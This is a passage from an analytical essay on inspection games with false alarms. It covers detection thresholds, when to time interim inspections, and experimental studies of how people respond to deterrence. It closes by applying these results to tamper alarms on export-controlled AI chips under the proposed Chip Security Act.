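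But violating is now worth 0.79 − 0.21 = 0.58 to every ordinary inspectee, so they all violate. The inspector's loss rises to about 89,400, and the hit rate rises to 100% because nobody is left to set off a false alarm. If the analyst recalculated with the new violation rate, the best policy would be to raise an alarm every time, which would deter everyone again and bring the next estimate of that rate close to zero.

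Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2004), in *Configuration of Detection Software*, compared decision theory and game theory as ways to configure software that detects fraud. Decision theory, which many firms use, assumes that the firm's settings do not influence fraudsters. They found that it often makes the software too sensitive or not sensitive enough, and that game theory leads to lower costs under most circumstances. They also note that decision theory can cost the same or less when both sides move at once and the two methods recommend similar settings, and that game theory requires estimates of the fraudsters' payoffs, which are harder to get than estimates of how common fraud is.

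A reply in the same journal, *Exploring Relations Between Decision Analysis and Game Theory*, argues that decision analysis can handle strategic behaviour just as well in many settings. The two positions are compatible in the case above. The analyst wrongly assumed that the violation rate would stay the same when the threshold changed. An analyst who predicted the violation rate separately for each threshold would have kept the old threshold.

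Someone still has to act on the alarms, and a sensible person who knows that nearly all of them are false will be reluctant to. With ten violators in 100,000 checks, following up an alarm gives the inspector an expected gain of 0.036 × 0.5 = 0.018 and an expected loss of 0.964 × 0.05 = 0.048, so each follow-up inspection is a mistake when judged on its own. It is worthwhile only because the rule that requires it deters the other 99,990 inspectees from violating.

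Kirstein recounts a dispute about appeals courts that raises the same problem. Shavell had analysed a system in which only parties with a legitimate case appeal, assuming that judges infer nothing from the appeal itself. Schwartz objected that strategic judges would. A judge who knows that every appeal is justified has no reason to examine any of them, and then people with unjustified cases benefit from appealing too. Shavell replied that judges should not reason this way, given the results, and could not defend it in a written opinion. Kirstein is not convinced, since an experienced judge can find acceptable wording for a conclusion reached on other grounds. If he is right, inspectors who must give reasons for dismissing an alarm could still dismiss it because most alarms are false, and then record a different reason. Requiring a follow-up inspection after every reading above the threshold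 leaves them less room to do this.

People can also raise the threshold without touching the equipment. In July 2012 three trespassers cut through three fences at Y-12, a US Department of Energy (DOE) plant that stores highly enriched uranium for nuclear weapons, and defaced the storage building. The alarms worked, but according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012), one officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. Another pointed a camera at the area but did not notice the trespassers in the picture. Officers who heard them hammering on the wall assumed they were maintenance workers.

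A senior official told the investigators that false alarms and too much reliance on stopgap measures for broken equipment may have made the guards complacent. The evidence is only suggestive, because the inquiry also found a backlog of repairs, a camera that had been out of service for about six months and a split between the contractors who ran the equipment and the guards. Y-12 then tried to reduce false alarms, but this proved difficult. The DOE Office of Inspector General (2015) later reported that the plant's Argus security system did not work well with older wiring and sensors. False and nuisance alarms increased significantly, and operators said that dealing with them kept them from working efficiently.

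### Treating one alarm as proof

A single alarm does not prove a violation, even when false alarms are rare. In the running example, only one honest inspectee in 740 sets off an alarm, and an alarm is about 370 times as probable after a violation as after compliance. An accuser could present these figures as overwhelming evidence, but if ten inspectees in 100,000 violate, 27 honest inspectees set off an alarm for every violator who does.

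The follow-up inspection has to supply the evidence that the alarm does not. Suppose it recognises 95% of violations and wrongly condemns 1% of honest inspectees. If it reports a violation, the odds that one occurred rise from 1:27 to about 3.5:1, a probability of 78%. An inspector that punished on this basis would still be wrong more than one time in five. A second follow-up of the same quality that also reported a violation would raise the probability to 99.7%, but only if its errors were independent of those of the first. Repeating the same measurement is unlikely to meet this condition, because a benign fault such as a worn contact will produce the same suspicious reading again. The second check therefore has to examine something else, such as the physical state of the casing rather than the sensor's signal.

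The chance that an alarm is real also depends on the size of the reading. At the same violation rate, a reading just above the threshold of 3 comes from a violation less than 1% of the time, a reading of 4 about 15% and a reading of 5 about 78%. An inspector who records only "alarm" or "no alarm" can't use this information to decide which cases to investigate first.

### Telling deterrence from poor detection

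If a low hit rate is a sign of success, inspectors who never catch anyone can excuse failure by claiming to have deterred everyone. Their records alone cannot show whether violations are rare or are being missed, because the number of confirmed violations depends on the product of the violation rate and the detection probability, and very different pairs have the same product. Here are two programmes with 100,000 checks each.

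| | Deterrence works | Detection fails |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 10 | 500 |
| Detection probability | 50% | 1% |
| Real alarms | 5 | 5 |
| False alarms | 135 | 134 |
| Missed violations | 5 | 495 |

Both inspectors report about 140 alarms, five of which were real. The false alarms show only that the sensors are on and that nobody has changed the threshold.

A falling number of confirmed violations is also a poor guide to how often violations occur. In the results of Avenhaus and Zamir, raising the penalty from 0.4 to 6 cut the probability that a plant diverted material and was caught from 74% to 6%, but the probability that it diverted material and was not caught rose from 12% to 35%. Someone counting only confirmed cases would conclude that the heavier penalty had nearly ended diversion, but it had only roughly halved the total probability, from 86% to 41%.

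Planted test violations can show whether an inspector keeps to its announced rule, and they also measure the detection probability. The share that lead to an alarm and a proper response is the estimate. Twenty tests are enough to tell apart the two programmes in the table, since the first would catch about ten and the second most likely none. Showing that a programme clears the deterrence floor takes a result well above that floor. If the floor is 50%, catching 15 out of 20 is good evidence that the programme clears it, because a detection probability of exactly 50% would produce a result at least that good only about 2% of the time.

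The Y-12 break-in shows that such a test has to cover the guards' response as well as the equipment. An assessment two months earlier had indicated a high probability of detecting intruders, but the Inspector General noted that it covered only the alarm system. Deterrence depends on the chance that a violation has consequences. If sensors register 90% of intrusions and guards respond properly to half of the alarms, that chance is 45%, which is below the floor in the running example. In routine equipment tests, officials checked only that a device was sending a signal, not that all of its features worked, and nobody knew how long one important feature had been broken. The inquiry concluded that with this feature working, the guards would probably have detected the trespassers as soon as they entered the security zone.

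The tests must also remain secret. When inspectors returned to Y-12 after the break-in, one of them found a copy of a test in a guard's patrol vehicle the day before a sample of the guards was due to take it. The DOE Office of Inspector General opened a special review, and the inspectors suspended testing until they had rewritten the questions. That test covered the guards, not the sensors, but guards who know the date of a staged intrusion can spoil its result in the same way.

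Planted violations measure detection only for the methods that the tester thinks of. The 500 violators in the second programme may have found a method that leaves almost no trace, even though the inspector catches half of the violations staged with an older one. The inspector can check for this by giving the full follow-up inspection to randomly chosen cases that raised no alarm. If there were 495 missed violations among nearly 100,000 such cases, 600 of these inspections would find at least one about 95% of the time, compared with about 3% in the first programme, which has five missed violations. These inspections cost far more than twenty staged violations and work only if they can recognise a method that the routine test misses.

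Staged violations also change what an alarm means to the people who answer it. If the tester stages 100 violations among 100,000 checks, and ten real ones occur, the staff receive about 50 alarms from staged violations, 5 from real ones and 135 false ones. They cannot tell which is which, but 29% of the alarms now come from a staged or real violation, compared with 3.6% without the staged ones. Staging the violations adds about 50 follow-up inspections, and it makes an officer who silences an alarm without looking much more likely to be caught.

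## False alarms when inspections are spread over time

In the games described so far, a violation either succeeds or fails, and its timing doesn't matter. But violators often gain more the longer they go undetected. Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, describe a town that lets its sewage run into a river and saves money until the environment department finds out. Likewise, a governed chip's owner who disables a restriction gains computing time until someone notices.

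Avenhaus and Canty model this with a fixed period, such as a year, with its length set to 1. A thorough inspection at the end finds any violation. Before that, the inspector makes one or more quicker interim inspections, which miss an existing violation with probability β and raise a false alarm with probability α if there is none.

The letters b and d have new meanings here. A violator gains d times the share of the period that passes before detection, so d is the value of a whole period of undetected violation. Every violator is eventually detected and then incurs the penalty b. The inspector's loss is proportional to the same delay. When there is a false alarm, the two sides lose e and f as before, a follow-up inspection clears it up, and the game continues.

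The models assume that b is smaller than d. If b were larger, the closing inspection would deter everyone on its own, and interim inspections would only add false alarms.

### One interim inspection

Suppose the inspector makes one interim inspection at time t1, and the inspectee can see it happen. The inspectee then has two sensible times to begin a violation, at the start or just after the inspection. Starting at any other time only shortens the violation.

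A violator who starts at once gains d·t1 if the interim inspection finds the violation and d if it doesn't. One who waits is safe until the closing inspection but risks a false alarm first. The average payoffs are

start at once: d[(1 − β)t1 + β] − b

start after the inspection: d(1 − t1) − fα − b

A late inspection makes the first option better, and an early one makes the second better. They are equally good when

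t1 = (1 − β − fα/d)/(2 − β)

An inspectee who complies loses fα on average. Waiting and then violating is better than this if d(1 − t1) exceeds b. With t1 from the formula, the inspectee violates when

b/d < (1 + fα/d)/(2 − β)

The next table works this out for an interim inspection that misses half of all violations. It measures payoffs in units of d.

| | No false alarms | fα/d = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
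| Inspection time t1 | 0.333 | 0.313 |
| Violator's payoff before the penalty | 0.667 | 0.657 |
| Payoff from complying | 0 | −0.03 |
| Penalty b/d needed to deter | 0.67 | 0.69 |

Avenhaus's 2004 paper gives the inspection time in a longer form, (1 − β)A − (fα/d)[(1 − β)B + β], where A = 1/(2 − β) and B = (1 − β)/(2 − β). The square bracket simplifies to 1/(2 − β), which gives the formula above. The paper's condition for violation is also the same.

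False alarms raise the penalty needed to deter a violation because they hurt an honest inspectee more than a violator. In the table they lower the honest inspectee's payoff by 0.03 and the violator's by 0.01, so the penalty has to make up the difference of 0.02. A violator who starts at once never faces a false alarm. To make starting at once less attractive, the inspector has to inspect earlier, which leaves more time for a violation after the inspection. With b/d = 0.68, for example, the inspectee complies if there are no false alarms and violates if fα/d is 0.03.

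Halfway through the period is the best time for an inspection without errors. If the inspection misses half of all violations, it should come earlier, because a violation it misses continues to the end. With an inspection at the halfway point, starting a violation at once is worth 0.75 before the penalty, and the inspector needs a penalty of 0.75 instead of the 0.67 that is enough with the best timing.

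If the penalty is larger than deterrence requires, the exact inspection time matters less. With b/d = 0.75 and fα/d = 0.03, an inspection at any time between 0.25 and 0.44 deters. Avenhaus calls this range the "cone of deterrence", a term he takes from Kilgour. The formula's time always lies within the range, so the inspector can use it without knowing the penalty, but must still estimate fα/d.

If the penalty is too small to deter a violation, the inspectee violates at the start with probability 1/(2 − β) and otherwise just after the inspection. For β = 0.5, the probabilities are two thirds and one third. Postponing the inspection by a day lets an early violation go undetected for half a day longer on average, but shortens a late one by a whole day. With these probabilities the two effects cancel, so the inspector gains nothing by changing the date.

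### More inspections

Avenhaus and Canty extended the game to any number of interim inspections in *Playing for Time* (2005), and Avenhaus and Krieger give the proof in their 2020 book. With k interim inspections, the inspector deters if b/d is above

1/[1 + k(1 − β)] + (fα/d) · k[2 + (k − 1)(1 − β)]/(2[1 + k(1 − β)])

The first term falls towards zero as k increases. The second is the effect of false alarms, and for large k it grows by about half of fα/d with each inspection. An honest inspectee risks a false alarm at every inspection, but a violator does so only until it starts to violate. For β = 0.5, the penalties needed are:

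| Interim inspections | No false alarms | fα/d = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| 9 | 0.18 | 0.33 |

Enough inspections will deter any inspectee if there are no false alarms, but when false alarms are possible, adding inspections helps only up to the ninth. A tenth would very slightly raise the penalty needed for deterrence, and the formula for the best dates would put the first inspection before the period starts.

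Avenhaus and Krieger's book gives an example in which no number of inspections deters violation. The inspectee gains 110 from violating for the whole period, loses 20 if caught, and loses 10 from each false alarm. Each inspection misses 80% of violations and raises a false alarm 5% of the time. If the inspectee lost nothing from false alarms, 23 interim inspections would be enough to deter. With the loss of 10, the inspector does best with about 42 inspections, but even then the penalty would have to be about 23 to deter.

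### When the inspectee cannot see the inspection

An inspector may be able to inspect without the inspectee noticing, for instance by reading a remote sensor. The inspectee then cannot wait until after the inspection to violate, but the inspector would lose this advantage if the inspectee knew the date. In equilibrium the inspector therefore picks the date at random. Diamond solved this game in 1982 for error-free inspections.

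With errors, the inspector has to make every starting time up to some latest time t* equally good for a violator. A violator who waits another day gives up a day's gain but may avoid the inspection if it happens on that day. To balance these two effects, the inspector chooses date t with probability density

1/[(1 − β)(1 − t) − fα/d]

The density rises with t because a violator who avoids a later inspection has less time left to profit. The probabilities reach a total of 1 at

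t* = [1 − fα/(d(1 − β))] · (1 − e^−(1 − β))

where e is the base of natural logarithms, 2.718, not the cost of a false alarm. The inspector always inspects before t*, and nobody starts a violation later. The inspector deters if b/d is above 1 − t*. For β = 0.5, the penalties needed are:

| | No false alarms | fα/d = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectee sees the inspection | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Inspectee does not see it | 0.61 | 0.63 |

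If fα/d is 0.03 and b/d lies between 0.63 and 0.69, only a secret, random date deters. If b/d is above 0.69, a fixed, published date also deters.

Avenhaus's 2004 paper has two misprints here. It omits f from the formula for t*, and it reverses the condition for violation, so a heavier penalty would seem to encourage the inspectee to violate. The 2020 book gives the correct formula and condition.

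In this version the inspectee chooses in advance when to start violating and sticks to that time. Rothenstein and Zamir let it react to a false alarm. Their game has only one interim inspection, so an inspectee that has not yet violated when it hears an alarm knows that no other inspection will come before the end, and it does best to start violating at once. The game is zero-sum, so a false alarm does not directly change either side's payoff and matters only as information.

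This information helps the inspectee little. For β = 0.5, a violation lasts on average 60.7% of the period without false alarms, 60.8% with a false alarm rate of 5% and 61.3% with a rate of 20%. If the inspectee could see the inspection, the average would be 66.7% even without false alarms. Visible inspections therefore lengthen the average violation about ten times as much as a 20% false alarm rate does.

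### When detection has a deadline

A violation may also be worth nothing until it is complete. In its planning, the IAEA uses a "conversion time", the time needed to turn diverted material into part of a weapon. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus, 2001) models such cases with a critical time. If the inspector detects the violation within that time, the inspectee loses b, and otherwise it gains d, as in the games without dates.

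Suppose the inspector can make k inspections over L critical periods. If there are no false alarms, it chooses the k periods at random, each equally likely, and detects a violation in time with probability (k/L)(1 − β). This probability must be at least d/(b + d), the deterrence floor given earlier.

With false alarms, the inspector should inspect the early periods slightly more often. An inspectee who waits before violating risks false alarms in the meantime, so late violations are a little less attractive and need less inspection.

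Too many inspections can defeat deterrence here as well. If kfα is larger than b(1 − β) − dβ, the inspectee violates in the first period even if it is certain to be inspected then, because its expected loss from violating is smaller than its expected loss from false alarms over the whole span. With the payoffs of the running example, a false alarm rate of 1% and a detection probability of 75%, this happens above 500 inspections. The limit depends on the assumption that the game ends soon after a violation, so that the violator escapes all later false alarms. If false alarms continued, the violator would avoid only one of them. Avenhaus and Krieger's book examines how sensitive the solution is to this assumption.

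### Choosing the false alarm rate

In these models the inspector can also choose the false alarm rate α, and the detector curve then determines β. A very high false alarm rate can fail to deter, because a violator keeps what it gained before the inspection.

Avenhaus and Krieger's book illustrates this for one observable interim inspection with a weak test (δ = 1.5), a penalty of 8 and a false alarm cost of 4.5. The table shows which false alarm rates deter violation for three values of violating for the whole period.

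| Gain d | False alarm rates that deter |
|---|---|
| 9 | Above about 0.4% |
| 12 | Between about 8% and 88% |
| 14 | None |

If d = 12 and the inspector always raises an alarm, an honest inspectee loses 4.5 for certain. The inspector would do best to inspect at about time 0.31. An inspectee who violates at the start then gains 3.75 before the inspection and loses 8 when caught, a net loss of 4.25, so violating is slightly better than complying.

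A bound inspector would again announce the lowest rate that deters. For d = 14, the inspector would have to change something other than the rate, such as the test or the penalty.

### Whether planners can ignore false alarms

Avenhaus and Krieger (2011), in *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, ask whether false alarms matter when the IAEA and its European counterpart, EURATOM, plan unannounced inspections of nuclear plants. They study two interim inspections in a year. Although the inspections are unannounced, the operator sees each one when it happens and can start a violation right afterwards.

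They compare an inspector that fixes both dates at the start of the year with one that chooses the second date only after the first inspection. The inspector that waits can learn from a false alarm, because once the follow-up has cleared it, no violation can have begun. Yet the best dates and both sides' payoffs are the same in the two versions. Only the operator's probabilities of violating differ, and the authors suggest that the operator adjusts them to cancel the inspector's advantage. They admit a weakness in this explanation, since an inspector that never errs also knows after each inspection whether a violation has begun, but the operator's probabilities are then the same in both versions.

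They conclude that planners may ignore false alarms when choosing inspection dates, because they expect the resulting change in the dates, of the order of fα/d, to be very small. Clearing up the alarms can still cause technical and organisational problems.

That is right if fα/d is as small as they expect. Suppose the operator loses a tenth as much from a false alarm as it gains from a full year of violation, the false alarm rate is 1%, and an inspection misses half of all violations. Then fα/d is 0.001, and the best inspection dates, three and six months into the year, each move by less than half a day.

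But the paper's numerical example uses fα/d = 0.1, which moves the inspections to just under two months and four and a half months. The penalty needed for deterrence rises from 0.5 to 0.625, although the paper gives 0.575 because of an arithmetic error. The example has b/d = 0.75, so the inspector still deters violations.

Ignoring false alarms is riskier when planners decide how many inspections to make. For β = 0.5, extra inspections stop helping after the 61st if fα/d is 0.001, but after only the fourth if it is 0.1. A planner who ignored false alarms would expect every extra inspection to strengthen deterrence.

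## How people respond to inspection in experiments and audits

The calculations so far assume that both sides know the payoffs and respond to them exactly. Experimenters can test this assumption by having people play inspection games for money. The experimenters set the payoffs and see every violation, including those that inspectors miss.

### Heavier penalties

Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, tested Tsebelis's claim that a heavier penalty reduces inspections and leaves violations unchanged. His 196 subjects, recruited at the University of Leipzig, first earned money in a knowledge quiz. Half then became inspectees and half inspectors for 30 rounds, with new partners in each round. An inspectee could steal from another inspectee, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. An inspector could pay 5 points to check one inspectee and received 10 points for finding a theft.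 A caught thief paid 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half, and Rauhut varied which penalty came first.

An inspector with these payoffs breaks even when half of the inspectees steal, so the theory predicts a theft rate of 50% under both penalties. It also predicts that the inspection rate will fall from 83% under the light penalty to 20% under the heavy one.

Both theft and inspection rates fell. Rauhut's 2006 conference slides give preliminary estimates of a fall of about 21 percentage points for theft and 15 for inspection, where the theory predicts 0 and 63. Rauhut and Junker (2009) link these two departures from the theory in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*. Under the heavy penalty, inspectors checked more than 20% of the time, so stealing lost money on average and fewer than half of the inspectees stole. Inspecting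 then lost money too, but inspectors did not cut back enough. Under the light penalty they inspected too little, and more than half of the inspectees stole.

Rauhut concludes that people learn only slowly in inspection games. Rauhut and Junker simulated players who misjudge how others behave and players who make random errors in their own choices, and they think real people do both. On their account, a heavier penalty deters because inspectors don't reduce inspections as much as would be profitable. But participants played only fifteen rounds with each penalty. An agency with years of records and a budget office looking for savings might cut its inspections much further, which would bring the outcome closer to Tsebelis's prediction.

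Penalties don't always deter in experiments. In *An experimental test of the deterrence hypothesis*, Hörisch and Strassmair (2008) let subjects steal from another participant's payoff, described the task in neutral words, and varied the size and probability of the punishment. Comparing different subjects, they found that people stole more as the incentives against stealing grew, except when these were very strong. Selfish subjects behaved as deterrence theory predicts, so the increase must have come from the others. A weak penalty may therefore be worse than none for people who would have held back anyway.

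*Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) compared fines for violators with bonuses for people who comply. In theory, the fines reduce violations and the bonuses increase them. To see why, suppose an employer pays 8 for a check that saves a wage of 20 if the worker has shirked. The employer breaks even when 40% of workers shirk. If it also collects a fine of 10 from each shirker it catches, it breaks even at about 27%. If it instead pays a bonus of 10 to each diligent worker it checks, it breaks even at 60%.

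In the experiment, fines did deter shirking. The research briefing on an earlier version of the study, *Bankers, beware*, reports that bonuses did not make people work harder and that employers and workers together earned 19% more with fines than with bonuses. Employers gained from the fines, but workers earned less than without them. The result doesn't contradict Tsebelis, because the inspector keeps the fine, as in Chiarini and Marzano's tax game.

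### Announced rules and targeted audits

In Rauhut's experiment the inspectors acted freely. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, instead had a computer inspect by a fixed rule, so their 114 Purdue University students faced the equivalent of a bound inspector.

The rule came from a model that Harrington (1988) built to explain why firms often comply although inspections are rare and fines low. It sorts inspectees into a lenient group and a strict group. In the experiment, students in the lenient group faced a 20% chance of inspection and a fine of 50. Those caught violating moved to the strict group, where the chance was 50% and the fine 300. A student who passed an inspection in the strict group returned to the lenient group with a probability of 10% or 90%, depending on the treatment. Each student made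 61 choices across seven treatments, which also varied the cost of complying.

The table shows violations in the strict group.

| Cost of complying | Chance of release after passing an inspection | Predicted violation rate | Observed violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 90% | 0% | 15% |
| 100 | 90% | 0% | 18% |
| 100 | 10% | 0% | 22% |
| 200 | 90% | 0% | 37% |
| 200 | 10% | 100% | 49% |
| 375 | 90% | 100% | 64% |
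| 375 | 10% | 100% | 81% |

When complying costs 200, an expected fine of 150 is too small to deter violations on its own. But the model predicts that people will still comply if passing an inspection usually returns them to the lenient group, where violating costs little. Lowering the chance of release from 90% to 10% should therefore move everybody from complying to violating, but it raised the violation rate by only 12 percentage points.

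Nearly every change was in the direction the model predicted, but the students responded gradually where the model predicts an abrupt change. Cason and Gangadharan explain this by assuming that people sometimes choose the worse option, but do so less often when the mistake costs them more. They also tested whether risk aversion could account for the pattern, and estimated that the students had none. The pattern did not come from a mix of students who always violated and students who always complied, since every student violated at least a third of the time and complied at least 15% of the time.

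Gradual responses matter for an inspector that announces α0, because an indifferent inspectee who chooses with errors will violate about half the time. For a choice between two options, the model gives

violation rate = 1/(1 + exp(M/μ))

where M is the amount by which complying beats violating and μ measures how error-prone the person is. The following table applies this to the running example with μ = 0.2, a value chosen only for illustration.

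| Announced false alarm rate | M | Violation rate | Inspector's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.135% (α0) | 0 | 50% | −0.375 |
| 1% | 0.50 | 8% | −0.048 |
| 8% | 0.88 | 1.2% | −0.010 |
| 20% | 0.95 | 0.9% | −0.014 |

The inspector now does best at a false alarm rate of about 8%, about sixty times α0, and roughly one alarm in eight is real. The exact figures depend on μ, but an inspector facing people like these students needs a wide margin above the deterrence condition.

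False alarms can also undermine a rule that targets past violators. Cason and Gangadharan's inspections were always correct, but they discuss a model by Greenberg (1984) that adds a third group, for habitual offenders, which nobody can leave. They note that a few false alarms would be enough to put every firm in that group eventually, and the inspector would then have to inspect all of them in every period. A targeting rule therefore needs a way for honest inspectees to leave the targeted group.

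Evidence from outside the laboratory is much scarcer, because researchers rarely know whether uninspected firms were complying. Cason and Gangadharan describe two studies. Helland (1998) found that regulators inspected American pulp and paper firms more often for one or two quarters after catching them in a violation, as in Harrington's model. Eckert (2004) found that inspecting Canadian petroleum storage sites reduced their later violations only slightly. Neither researcher could assign inspections at random. If regulators concentrate on past violators, the sites they visit are also the most likely to violate again, so a simple comparison with other sites would make inspections look less effective than they are.

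An audit's effect on later behaviour also depends on which years it covers. In an experiment on tax reporting by Alm and colleagues (1993), also described by Cason and Gangadharan, a discovered violation guaranteed audits of either earlier or later years. Audits of later years produced less compliance, because a person could cheat until the first audit and then report honestly for the two years under scrutiny. Audits of earlier years did not allow this strategy, but they require surviving evidence, such as a tax return, and a past discharge into a river usually leaves none.

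### When people see the penalty but not the inspections

A government can publish a new fine in a day, but few people know how often inspectors check. Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, examined what potential violators conclude from the penalty alone. In July and August 2025, they ran an online experiment with 675 participants in groups of three. One member of each group could take 1,500 points, worth almost €9, that would otherwise go to the German Red Cross. Another chose the probability of detection, between 25% and 85%, and a higher probability cost more. Depending on the treatment, the penalty of 100 to 1,900 points came from the third member, the member who chose the detection probability, or a random draw by the computer.

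The potential takers saw the penalty but not the detection probability. Before deciding, they guessed the detection probability for each possible penalty and could earn 2,000 points for a correct guess.

Where a person had chosen the penalty, the enforcers picked higher detection probabilities alongside higher penalties, the opposite of what Rauhut's inspectors did. His inspectors earned money from catching thieves and had less to do when fewer people stole, while these enforcers received no reward for a detection and paid out of their own pockets to protect a donation. The pattern rests on few cases, since only 27 of the 151 groups in these treatments had a penalty of 1,300 or more.

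The takers did not anticipate this, and their average guess about the chance of detection barely changed with the penalty. About 34% expected more detection at higher penalties, 33% expected less, and the rest expected no change or showed no clear pattern. Higher penalties still reduced taking directly, without making people think detection was more likely.

Friehe and colleagues conclude that a heavier penalty may not raise the perceived risk of detection unless people also receive credible information about enforcement. That supports half of the argument for inspector leadership, that inspectees who cannot see the inspector's rule do not work it out for themselves. The experiment had no treatment in which the enforcer announced the detection probability, so it does not measure the effect of an announcement. It also found only weak evidence that beliefs mattered. Takers who expected a detection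 probability of at least 55% took less often, but the difference was only marginally significant, and only after the researchers controlled for personal characteristics.

### The risk of being punished while innocent

Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, tested on students in Milan whether false alarms weaken compliance, as the deterrence condition implies. Each student had €10 and could steal another €10 from an anonymous partner. The fine was also €10, so a thief who was certain to be caught ended up exactly where an honest student did. The researchers then introduced errors. In the first part, 48 students made a decision under each of these conditions:

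| Innocent students fined | Thieves who escaped the fine | Students who stole |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 29.2% |
| 25% | 25% | 77.1% |
| 0% | 50% | 81.3% |
| 50% | 0% | 86.5% |

The theory of inspector leadership assumes that an indifferent inspectee complies. In the first row, about 70% of indifferent inspectees complied, and 30% stole from a stranger for no gain.

Fining the innocent weakened deterrence at least as much as letting thieves escape. Another 144 students made a single decision each, and the gap was wider: 91.7% stole when half of the innocent were fined, compared with 75.0% when half of the thieves escaped. On average, theft brought €5 more than honesty in both cases, but the risks differed. If half of the innocent are fined, an honest student gets either €10 or nothing, and a thief is sure of €10. If half of the thieves escape, an honest student is sure of €10, and a thief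 gets either €10 or €20. Someone who dislikes risk will care more about avoiding the chance of getting nothing than about the chance of getting €20.

Rizzolli and Stanca checked this explanation by changing how much the students started with, so that the two kinds of error put the same sums at stake, and the difference disappeared. They found no sign that people also respond to the injustice of a wrongful fine.

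These large effects come from a design in which any error makes theft profitable, because the fine only cancels the gain. They are not evidence that a 1% false alarm rate would do comparable harm where the penalty is well above what deterrence requires. Falsely accused students also paid the full fine, because there was no follow-up inspection. In the running example, a follow-up limits the loss from a false alarm to a tenth of the penalty, and an extra percentage point of missed violations weakens deterrence twenty times as much as an extra percentage point of false alarms.

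Rizzolli and Tremewan (2018), in *Hard labor in the lab*, studied the trade-off between punishing the innocent and letting thieves go unpunished. Their 146 subjects in Vienna could each take up to €5 from another participant. A severe procedure punished 90% of thieves and 50% of the innocent, and a lenient one punished 50% and 10%. Both made punishment 40 percentage points more likely for a thief, so a subject indifferent to risk should respond to them in the same way. The punishment was a fine for some subjects and, for the others, the chore of positioning 96 sliders on a screen. The researchers set each person's fine at what that person would have paid to avoid the chore.

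When the punishment was a fine, the procedure made no difference, with 57% stealing under the lenient one and 56% under the severe one. When the punishment was a chore, 63% stole under the lenient procedure and 49% under the severe one. Rizzolli and Tremewan suggest that a severe procedure and a non-monetary punishment both express stronger disapproval. Their data fit this reading but do not test it directly.

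Thieves took about €4.10 on average without punishment and between €4.46 and €5 with it, because the punishment was the same for a small theft as for a large one. A fixed penalty may thus reduce the number of violators but give the remaining ones no reason to stop at a small violation.

Other experiments have had conflicting results on which error does more harm. Rizzolli and Tremewan report that Marchegiani and colleagues (2016) found wrongful punishment more harmful to compliance than wrongful acquittal in a game between an employer and a worker. Markussen and colleagues (2016) found the two equally harmful in a game in which people contribute to a common fund. When their subjects voted on which error they would face, wrongful punishment became less harmful and wrongful acquittal more harmful. People may accept errors more readily under a rule they have agreed to, but those who voted for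 a rule may also have been the people it suited.

In both of Rizzolli's experiments, subjects learned the outcomes only at the end, so the results concern how people respond to the risk of wrongful punishment. The experiments do not test whether an honest person who has just been punished complies less afterwards, which may matter more to an inspector that tests the same inspectees every month.

### From students to firms and states

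The experiments agree best on the direction of people's responses. Most subjects violated less when the penalty was heavier, the chance of punishment higher or compliance cheaper, with Hörisch and Strassmair's result as the main exception. The size of these responses is harder to apply to real inspections. The stakes were at most a few tens of euros, and between 15% and 95% of subjects violated in most treatments. Violations may be a hundred times rarer in a working inspection regime, so inspectors there may have to keep following up alarms after a long run of false ones, which no inspector in these experiments had to do. The experimental inspectors also did not choose an alarm threshold, and the violators could not look for a method that was harder to detect.

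Firms and states also decide differently from students. Cason and Gangadharan defend their use of individuals by noting that individuals make many compliance decisions, such as what to report on a tax return. A large company can have lawyers and engineers calculate whether a violation is profitable, which might bring its behavior closer to the sharp threshold in the theory. But an employee may commit a violation that is against the company's interest, or a manager may comply because personal liability outweighs the company's gain. Researchers have no comparable population of states to sample, and a state's gains from a violation are not mainly financial. An inspector designing a regime for a firm or a state would have to estimate how sharply that particular inspectee responds, since a figure such as μ measured on students is of little use for predicting it.

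## Applying the results to governed AI chips

Before the results can be applied to governed AI chips, someone has to specify who inspects whom, which events count as a tamper alarm, and what an owner gains by tampering and loses if caught. A bill before the US Congress partly addresses the first two. The gains and losses, which experimenters set themselves in their studies, are still mostly guesses for governed chips.

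### Who inspects, and what counts as an alarm

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is meant to stop smugglers from moving advanced AI chips to China. Citing unnamed sources, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed by early December 2026 to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The Act was not yet law.

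Under the bill, the inspector is the US Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces export controls. The inspectees are mainly the companies that hold the chips abroad, including "neoclouds", firms that rent out AI computing. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a version of the bill, lists several ways to check on chips. Auditors can count the chips on site, a trusted company can attest that it still controls them, or a server at a known location can send each chip a signal and time the reply.

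The drafts differ on what counts as an alarm. An earlier one, published by the House Select Committee on China, required an exporter to report when it obtained "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. Huizenga's text lets Commerce require a report whenever a check fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination. A chip that merely stops answering counts as an alarm only under this newer rule, which therefore catches more violations but also produces more false alarms. Huizenga's text also allows a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism before a report is due. This works as a short follow-up in which the operator can clear up benign faults.

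It is uncertain whether Commerce will adopt the reporting rule. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) quotes the March 2026 committee text, which required Commerce to issue a rule that includes a reporting requirement. In Huizenga's June text, the rule "may include" one. The June text also does not direct Commerce to require kill switches, geofencing or, for location checks, physical changes to the hardware. The bill would therefore give an inspector readings to act on and leave the chips running.

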